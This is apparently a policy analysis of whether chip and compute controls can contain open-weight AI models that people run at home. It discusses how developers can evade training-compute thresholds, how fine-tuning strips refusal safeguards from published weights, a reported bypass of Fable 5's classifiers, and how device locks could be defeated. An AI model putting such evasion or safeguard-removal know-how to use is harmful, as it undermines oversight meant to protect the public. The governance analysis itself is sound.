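None of these limits exists in a form a government could rely on. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

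### Thresholds on training

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The usual estimate for the operations needed is

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where an MoE model counts only its active parameters. A model with GLM-5.2's 40B active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds.

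Running a model takes far less computation than training one. GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion operations per token, so a laptop generating one token per second would take about four million years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Target | Effect on a downloaded model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export thresholds | In force | Shipments of fast chips to restricted countries | Fewer top gaming cards in those countries |
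| Remote-access rule | In force | Restricted companies renting many chips abroad | None |
| Registry and location checks | Proposed | Smuggled AI chips | None |
| Cloud identity checks | Required for some exports | Customers who hide their identity or purpose | None |
| Limits built into chips | Not yet developed | Unlicensed use after sale | None on existing devices |
| Training thresholds | In force in the EU and California | Developers of the largest models | None |

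### What Ansari's two taxonomies found

Ansari's hardware taxonomy, published in April 2026, lists the mechanisms that governments could use immediately, including cloud providers' records, electricity monitoring, inspections and export controls. Nearly all of them apply to large facilities or the chip trade. The mechanisms that could restrict a chip after its sale still need years of research.

The taxonomy also describes how training thresholds lose their value as training methods improve, because a developer needs less computing each year for the same result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equivalent one would take 10²⁵ about two years later, and California's threshold would not cover it.

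Developers can also avoid a threshold deliberately. Ansari reports four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

1. Fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training.
2. Train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold.
3. Train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
4. Let a smaller model do more work on each answer.

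A second taxonomy, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published in September, covers the fourth method. Ansari points out that the European, American and British thresholds all ignore the computing that a model uses after training. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. That extra computing is slow on a home computer that streams the model's weights from disk.

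Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling models in use and finds that 15 of them rely on technology that commercial providers already use in production. These ratings apply only to models that companies run for their customers. Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage and does not rate it separately.

The gap is larger than it sounds, because the ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill. At home, the user also runs the model and can remove any safeguards in the weights by fine-tuning it. There is no provider to refuse or report a request. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five. The lack of coverage at home doesn't depend on the scores, though, because it follows from how the mechanisms work.

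### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on hardware controls has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Enough devices that can run them lie outside any control.
3. The models are capable enough to matter.
4. They run fast enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, hardware controls cannot contain a published model. The third and fourth must hold for the same model on the same device.

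### Can anyone take the weights back?

A government can order websites to delete a model and companies to stop offering it. Most people would then lose access, because few have hundreds of gigabytes of weights stored at home.

The order would make the model harder to find but would not remove every copy, and one surviving copy, which is as good as the original, is enough to supply everyone else. The 429 GB file for GLM-5.2 takes about three hours to transfer at the average American download speed of 310 megabits per second, a figure Rahman takes from Ookla's Speedtest. Sites in other countries may also ignore the order.

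Another objection is that recalling published models becomes less important as they go out of date. That is true where an attacker competes with a defender who has newer tools, as in much of computer security. But a model that can help someone with a pathogen today, for example, will still be able to do so in ten years. The first premise holds for determined users, although removing a model from popular sites would reduce casual use.

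### Could governments control ordinary devices?

The obvious reply to the second premise is to lower the export threshold and apply it to domestic sales too. The difficulty is how little computing one user needs. At 80 billion operations per token, running GLM-5.2 at 1 tok/s takes 0.08 trillion operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, that is a TPP of

0.08 × 16 = 1.3

Real programs use chips inefficiently, so a safer figure might be ten times as high, or 13. The present limit is about 370 times that figure, and the iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor exceeds 13 by a factor of about 20. A threshold low enough to stop one patient user would therefore cover almost every new phone and computer. Puri's comparison of workloads supports this conclusion.

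A limit on memory would not work much better. Rahman recommends memory thresholds for unregistered groups of AI chips. That makes sense for training, where the weights have to stay in fast memory, but a streaming program can leave most of them on the drive. To stop it, a government would also have to restrict large solid-state drives, which photographers, film editors and gamers buy.

Any new limit also would not affect the computers people already own. If a limit built into consumer chips took as long to develop and spread as Aarne and colleagues expect for AI chips, it would become common between 2032 and 2034.

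#### Locking devices to approved models

Governments could instead require manufacturers to make devices that run only approved models. For example, a device could recognise forbidden files by a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and home users already convert and compress models in dozens of ways, so this check would catch only people who made no effort to avoid it.

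The device could also try to recognise a language model by the calculations it performs. Ansari cites a system that identified AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such systems against people trying to fool them. In a home device, the chips that would run a language model also run games, edit photographs and transcribe speech, often using small AI models. NVIDIA tried a much simpler restriction in 2021, when it made gaming cards slow down if they detected cryptocurrency mining, but miners could bypass it completely by May 2022.

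A stricter version would allow only approved programs to run. Phones and games consoles already work roughly this way. On a computer, it would mean that nobody could write and run a program without permission, because a program for running models can be as short as the first version of colibrì.

Even then, owners have physical access to the device and unlimited time to look for flaws. Ansari describes how researchers repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's system for protecting code and data from a computer's own operating system. Attacks that require opening a chip in a laboratory are hard to repeat on thousands of machines, but once one person finds a software flaw, everyone else can download a way to exploit it.

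#### The cost to privacy and ordinary use

To enforce a lock, the authorities would need a way to learn which programs people run, or to disable devices that stopped reporting. Ansari notes that checking each use of a model intrudes on privacy more directly than checking each training run. Training runs involve a few companies, while checks on use would cover the private questions of anyone with a computer, including doctors, lawyers and journalists who run models locally to keep their work confidential.

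Students and small software companies would need approval for experiments that currently need none. Other countries would also have reason to object, since a few chip-producing states could decide what computers everywhere were allowed to do. For chips that an authority can disable remotely, Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

App stores could take the lighter step of refusing to carry programs for unapproved models, and many people would never look elsewhere. This might reduce impulsive misuse, such as making fake nude images of a classmate, but it would hardly delay someone willing to follow instructions for an hour. The second premise is the strongest of the four.

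### Are the models capable enough, and fast enough?

One objection to the third premise is that closed models stay ahead of published ones. A lead of several months lets software companies use the best closed model to find and repair flaws before a published model can exploit them. Kimi K3's poor results at attacking browsers suggest that closed models still had this lead in the hardest kinds of hacking in the summer of 2026.

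But a lead of a few months only delays the problem. Capabilities that worry governments in a closed model will probably be available for download within a year, unless developers stop publishing models. The delay helps when defenders use it, as they can by fixing software flaws. It helps much less when the defence takes years to build, as with new vaccines or the factories to make them.

The third premise is already true for less demanding kinds of misuse. Models can write convincing messages and working programs, and a fraudster doesn't need the best model.

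A model running at 1 token per second is too slow for live voice fraud or a large automated attack, but fast enough to give a few expert answers. The objection to the fourth premise, that this speed is too slow for anything serious, is therefore only partly right.

The two premises are weaker together than they look separately, because the models that run quickly at home are well behind the frontier and the ones closest to it run very slowly. A campaign that needs both top ability and speed therefore still can't be run at home.

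| Misuse | Capable enough? | Fast enough at home? | Can hardware controls prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages in bulk | Yes, small models | Yes | No |
| A few answers on a dangerous subject | Uncertain, and more likely with each release | Yes, by streaming | No |
| Searching software for flaws over several weeks | Partly | Yes, by streaming | No |
| Thousands of near-frontier agents at once | Partly | No | Largely |

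A limited form of the argument therefore holds. Hardware controls cannot keep a published model from patient individuals or stop misuse for which a small model is enough. The main exception is the table's last row, which covers cases where harm grows with the amount of computing.

### Published, leaked and stolen weights

The argument is about weights that a developer published on purpose. Such a model usually comes with a licence, documentation and code for running it, and volunteers often convert it for home computers within days.

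Weights can also become public through a leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy online about a week later. After that, nobody could recall it, just as if Meta had published it. Meta still had some legal influence, because a company can demand that websites remove a leaked file, and respectable businesses are unlikely to build products on one. A closed model might also leak without the code that runs it. Programmers would then have to work out its design from the weights, which could take much longer than supporting a documented model.

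Stolen weights may never become public. A foreign government or rival company that steals a model has good reason to keep it private, so there may be only a few copies. Consumer devices matter little in this case, because the thief would probably want to run the model for thousands of employees or agents, which requires data-centre chips. Export controls and chip tracking are therefore more useful here than against a published model, unless the thief later releases the file.

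In January 2025, the United States restricted exports of the weights themselves for certain advanced closed models, but not for published ones. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider set of rules that included this control. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

### Training the next model

Streaming does not help anyone train a frontier model at home. An RTX 5090 running at its full rated speed would take about 7,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A government that limits access to large numbers of AI chips can therefore still affect which models exist to be published.

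One threat to this form of control is distributed training, in which a developer spreads the work over many small sites to avoid rules about large ones. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled how well this could work. In the method he studied, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue. They communicate so rarely that an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection is enough.

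Rahman assumed the strictest rule proposed so far, which would require registration for any site with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman also assumed that the developer had about two years and that the authorities were actively searching. The last column of the table gives the size of an efficient, conventional training run that would produce an equally good model.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
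|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A proposed international ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A company could exceed the EU's threshold by training across many small sites, none large enough to require registration, at about three times the cost of using one data centre. At 10²⁶ operations, this method wastes more than nine tenths of the computing. The small sites cannot hold a model of the ideal size in memory, so they train a smaller one for too long, and the many separate copies diverge.

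The larger figures are uncertain. The largest published run that used this method trained a 72B model with about 5 × 10²³ operations, 0.5% of California's threshold. Rahman also assumed that the developer has enough good text to train on, which may not be true at the largest scale.

Distributed training weakens rules about large sites much more than rules about chips. The 34 sites in the EU example would together hold 544 data-centre chips, and because distributed training is inefficient, it needs more chips than an ordinary data centre would. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, since each site would send and receive less than many households do.

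### Serving millions of people

Serving a model to millions of users, or running many thousands of copies of it, also takes data-centre chips. Governments can find data centres through their electricity use, and can require their owners to check customers or withdraw a model. These controls apply to published models as much as to closed ones, so governments can use them on a company that offers Kimi K3 over the internet, but not on someone running it at home.

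The current American thresholds still allow large-scale use of a published model. A data centre just below the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, running GLM-5.2 at a tenth of its chips' rated speed, would generate roughly 900,000 tokens per second, as much as 900,000 laptops at one token per second each. That is enough to give about eight million people 10,000 tokens a day each. The rule could prevent a restricted company from renting enough chips to train a frontier model quickly, but not from running a popular service or a very large number of agents.

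Control over chips also depends on only a few companies being able to make them. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced processor manufacturing, and that China is investing heavily in its own industry. Estimates of China's progress range from generations behind in key equipment to near parity with recent Western designs. If China can make enough good chips for itself, American export rules will have much less influence over which models Chinese developers train and publish.

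## Other ways of controlling who gets a model

Developers and governments can control who gets a model by keeping its weights private, guarding them against theft or restricting who may publish and host them. Once the weights are public, the remaining options are safeguards trained into the model and better defences against its misuse.

### The decision to publish

Streaming from disk does not weaken a developer's control over a model whose weights are private, because users never get the weights. The developer can still refuse requests or withdraw the model.

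Many developers also release models in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive computer security programme, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block apparent help with hacking.

Releasing a model in stages is less useful when the weights are published, because each stage is permanent. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019 and could have stopped before the largest, but it could not have taken back the smaller ones.

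#### The block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it did so the same evening.

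The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which usually publishes its weights. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

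Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns.

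The order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. A similar order against GLM-5.2 would have stopped American companies from offering it but would not have affected anyone who already had the file.

The legal basis was less clear. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to specific customers, but never one this broad. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process in law.

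#### Testing before publication

A company that hosts a model can add a classifier after someone finds a problem, as Anthropic did, but a company that publishes weights has to find the problem before release. Before it published gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and the company went ahead with the release.

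Such tests can underestimate what people will later do with a model. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI governance from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how users can make a model more capable without changing its original training, by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or combining it with data the developer never had. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

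Extra tokens take a long time to generate on a slow home computer, but once someone has designed a better tool, anyone can copy it. The paper suggests that developers ask what a person with given resources could get from the model in a given time. For an open-weight model, that assessment should now include people with an ordinary PC, several weeks to wait and a version of the model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards.

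### The argument for open weights

The strongest public defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more access to computing. It came after Kimi K3's release, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) links the letter to Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

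The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue in the letter that open weights help security. Attackers already use AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and outsiders can examine an open model for faults that a closed developer might miss or hide. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect everyone.

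The June order supports the last point. Every Fable 5 customer lost the model in one evening, which could not have happened to a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines.

The signatories also accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They consider this a reason for better defences rather than a ban.

In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter and said the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

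Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

The blogger thezvi further objects, in *AI #179 Part 2*, that open weights mostly lack a benefit of open-source software, which is often safer because many people can check it. Programmers can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights in that way, and a corrected model does not replace copies that people have already downloaded. thezvi also points out that many signatories would profit from cheap models, though the same suspicion applies to Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

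Interconnects notes that people also called open weights extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of concern passed. It adds that a country that bans open models would lose its influence over them. The earlier false alarms are a good reason to demand specific evidence of danger, but they provide little evidence about models that can write working attacks on browsers, which neither GPT-2 nor GPT-4 could do.

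The letter is convincing about most open-weight models, which have many uses and no unusual dangers. It is much less convincing about models that could help with a biological attack, because the benefit to defenders may come years too late.

### Guarding private weights

The size of a frontier model gives its developer some protection against theft. A thief who breaks into the developer's systems still has to move the file out, which takes

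time = file size in bits ÷ transfer rate

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, as Anthropic announced in May 2025. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical model with 3 trillion weights.

| Bits per weight | File size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 GB | 56 days | 13 hours |
| 4.5 | 1,690 GB | 16 days | 3.8 hours |
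| 2.5 | 940 GB | 9 days | 2.1 hours |

Quantisation therefore leaves the security team with only a third to a sixth as much time to notice the transfer. The thief would usually have to compress the file first, which takes a good deal of work inside the developer's own systems and creates another chance of detection. But a developer that serves its model at low precision already has a compressed file. A larger file takes longer to copy, but the delay helps only if someone is monitoring transfers.

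Streaming makes a leak of model weights more serious, though it does not make the weights easier to steal. A leaked model of this size was once useful mainly to organisations with data-centre hardware, but now a patient individual could run it too.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, without access to its weights. A November 2026 joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Developers can respond by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious patterns of use. In its letter, Microsoft defends distillation in general as an ordinary research technique but accepts that the law should target unlawful forms of it.

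### What download sites can do

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face. A site can delete a model, refuse to host modified versions or make users identify themselves before downloading. These measures work well against casual users and companies that want to follow the rules.

Other ways of controlling who gets a model do not work well against copies. Home users depend on converted files, which volunteers upload under their own names, so one popular model may exist in hundreds of versions. Fingerprint checks, such as the one in the streaming program slotstream, also let users verify a copy without trusting its host, so a file from an unknown site would be just as good.

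Similarly, the two committee chairmen write in their joint report that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. They consider such models much harder to trace than the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to replace.

### American law

#### The January 2025 rule

The first American export control on weights covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It exempted all published models because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights then outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it.

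The second exemption would have grown as open-weight models improved. By December 2026, the rule would have covered only the newest closed models. The government never tested the rule in practice because the Commerce Department abandoned the wider set of rules, saying they would have stifled innovation.

A rule against publishing weights would probably face a challenge in court. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. No court has settled whether it also protects weights. Kahn quotes a security researcher who noted that attempts to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s generally failed. Encryption programs were files that people could copy, so they are a better comparison for published weights than for Fable 5, which ran only on servers that Anthropic could switch off.

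#### The House chairmen's report

The joint report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. Under these recommendations, the government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would test them systematically. It would also create a standard list of the AI components in a product and support an American open-weight programme.

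These measures could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do little about misuse at home because they apply to contractors and infrastructure operators. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, also favour more support for American open models. If these policies succeed, home users will have more good models to choose from.

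The Chinese government may have more influence over the supply of open-weight models. The chairmen write that it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the best new open-weight models would probably come from American companies, whose open-weight models were further behind the frontier in early December.

#### Bills before Congress

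*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The last column of the table is an inference from how each bill would work. A bill's effect on a particular developer would depend on its final definitions.

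| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Could stop a dangerous model before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Developers would need permission to publish |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testing inside companies, a power to block release, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Could stop publication, and liability might discourage it |

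A power to block release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it is useless once the weights are published. Liability under the SAFE AI Act might also be a greater burden for developers of open-weight models, who cannot monitor or correct copies that other people run.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set duties according to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. After an initial look at the bill, thezvi reported that full licensing would apply only to companies with very high revenue and AI spending. One early critic accepted that this would not end open-weight development but feared that the regulator could change the thresholds later. thezvi replied that no law can both leave every open model unrestricted and prevent catastrophic misuse.

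The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. According to thezvi, it covers only hosted models, because nobody can switch off published weights.

American law also has limited power over foreign developers. Congress could order American sites to remove a Chinese model and forbid companies to use it, but the developer could still publish it in China. Amodei therefore argues that mandatory testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk from biological weapons, which threaten China too.

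### Safeguards inside the weights

Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model. An open-weight developer can publish similar classifiers, but a home user can run the model without them. A safeguard stays with the model file only if it is part of the weights.

The most common alternative is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can easily undo this, because the model still has the knowledge and only its responses have to change. The House chairmen put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Once one person has done this and published the result, everyone else can just download it.

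A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9B weights. This did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

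That is still a modest amount of computing. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which an RTX 5090 would complete in eight hours at its full rated speed. Finding the right text may be harder than getting the computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less against a user who already has the relevant documents.

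Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers may need, and a developer would have to train a second model for them. Modular training is meant to avoid this by confining a type of knowledge to one part of the weights, which the developer can leave out of the published file. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a method of this kind on a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after removal took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as restoring it after a standard method of making a model forget. In his reply, Amodei also describes more recent work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer.

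Neither result shows that such safeguards would hold in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The ability to hack would be especially hard to remove, because it depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. Filtering is most promising for specialised knowledge that few people need, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Running the model at home does not remove these safeguards, but it prevents the developer from adding others later.

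### Preparing before the abilities spread

Some defences work wherever a model runs, because they protect the target of an attack. Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations early use of Anthropic's strongest hacking model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump created by executive order on 2 June.

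Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous gave defenders little time to prepare. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported only five months later, in September, that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. That model was probably GLM-5.3, which colibrì can stream on a home computer.

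Five months is enough time to fix many flaws in browsers and operating systems that update themselves, but too short for hospital equipment, factory controllers and old routers, some of which will never get an update. The chairmen also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

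In biology, the main defence of this kind is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer before making anything suspicious. Someone with a helpful model would still need the DNA, so screening works even if the model runs on a laptop that no authority can monitor.

Screening fails if an attacker can find a supplier that does not screen. The software also needs regular updates. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins, and screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

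*Position* recommends measures of this kind, which it calls societal resilience, as a complement to controls on models and companies. Home use weakens these measures less than other controls, but they take time and money. Governments would need to begin the slowest ones, such as building vaccine factories, long before a model with the relevant abilities is available to download.
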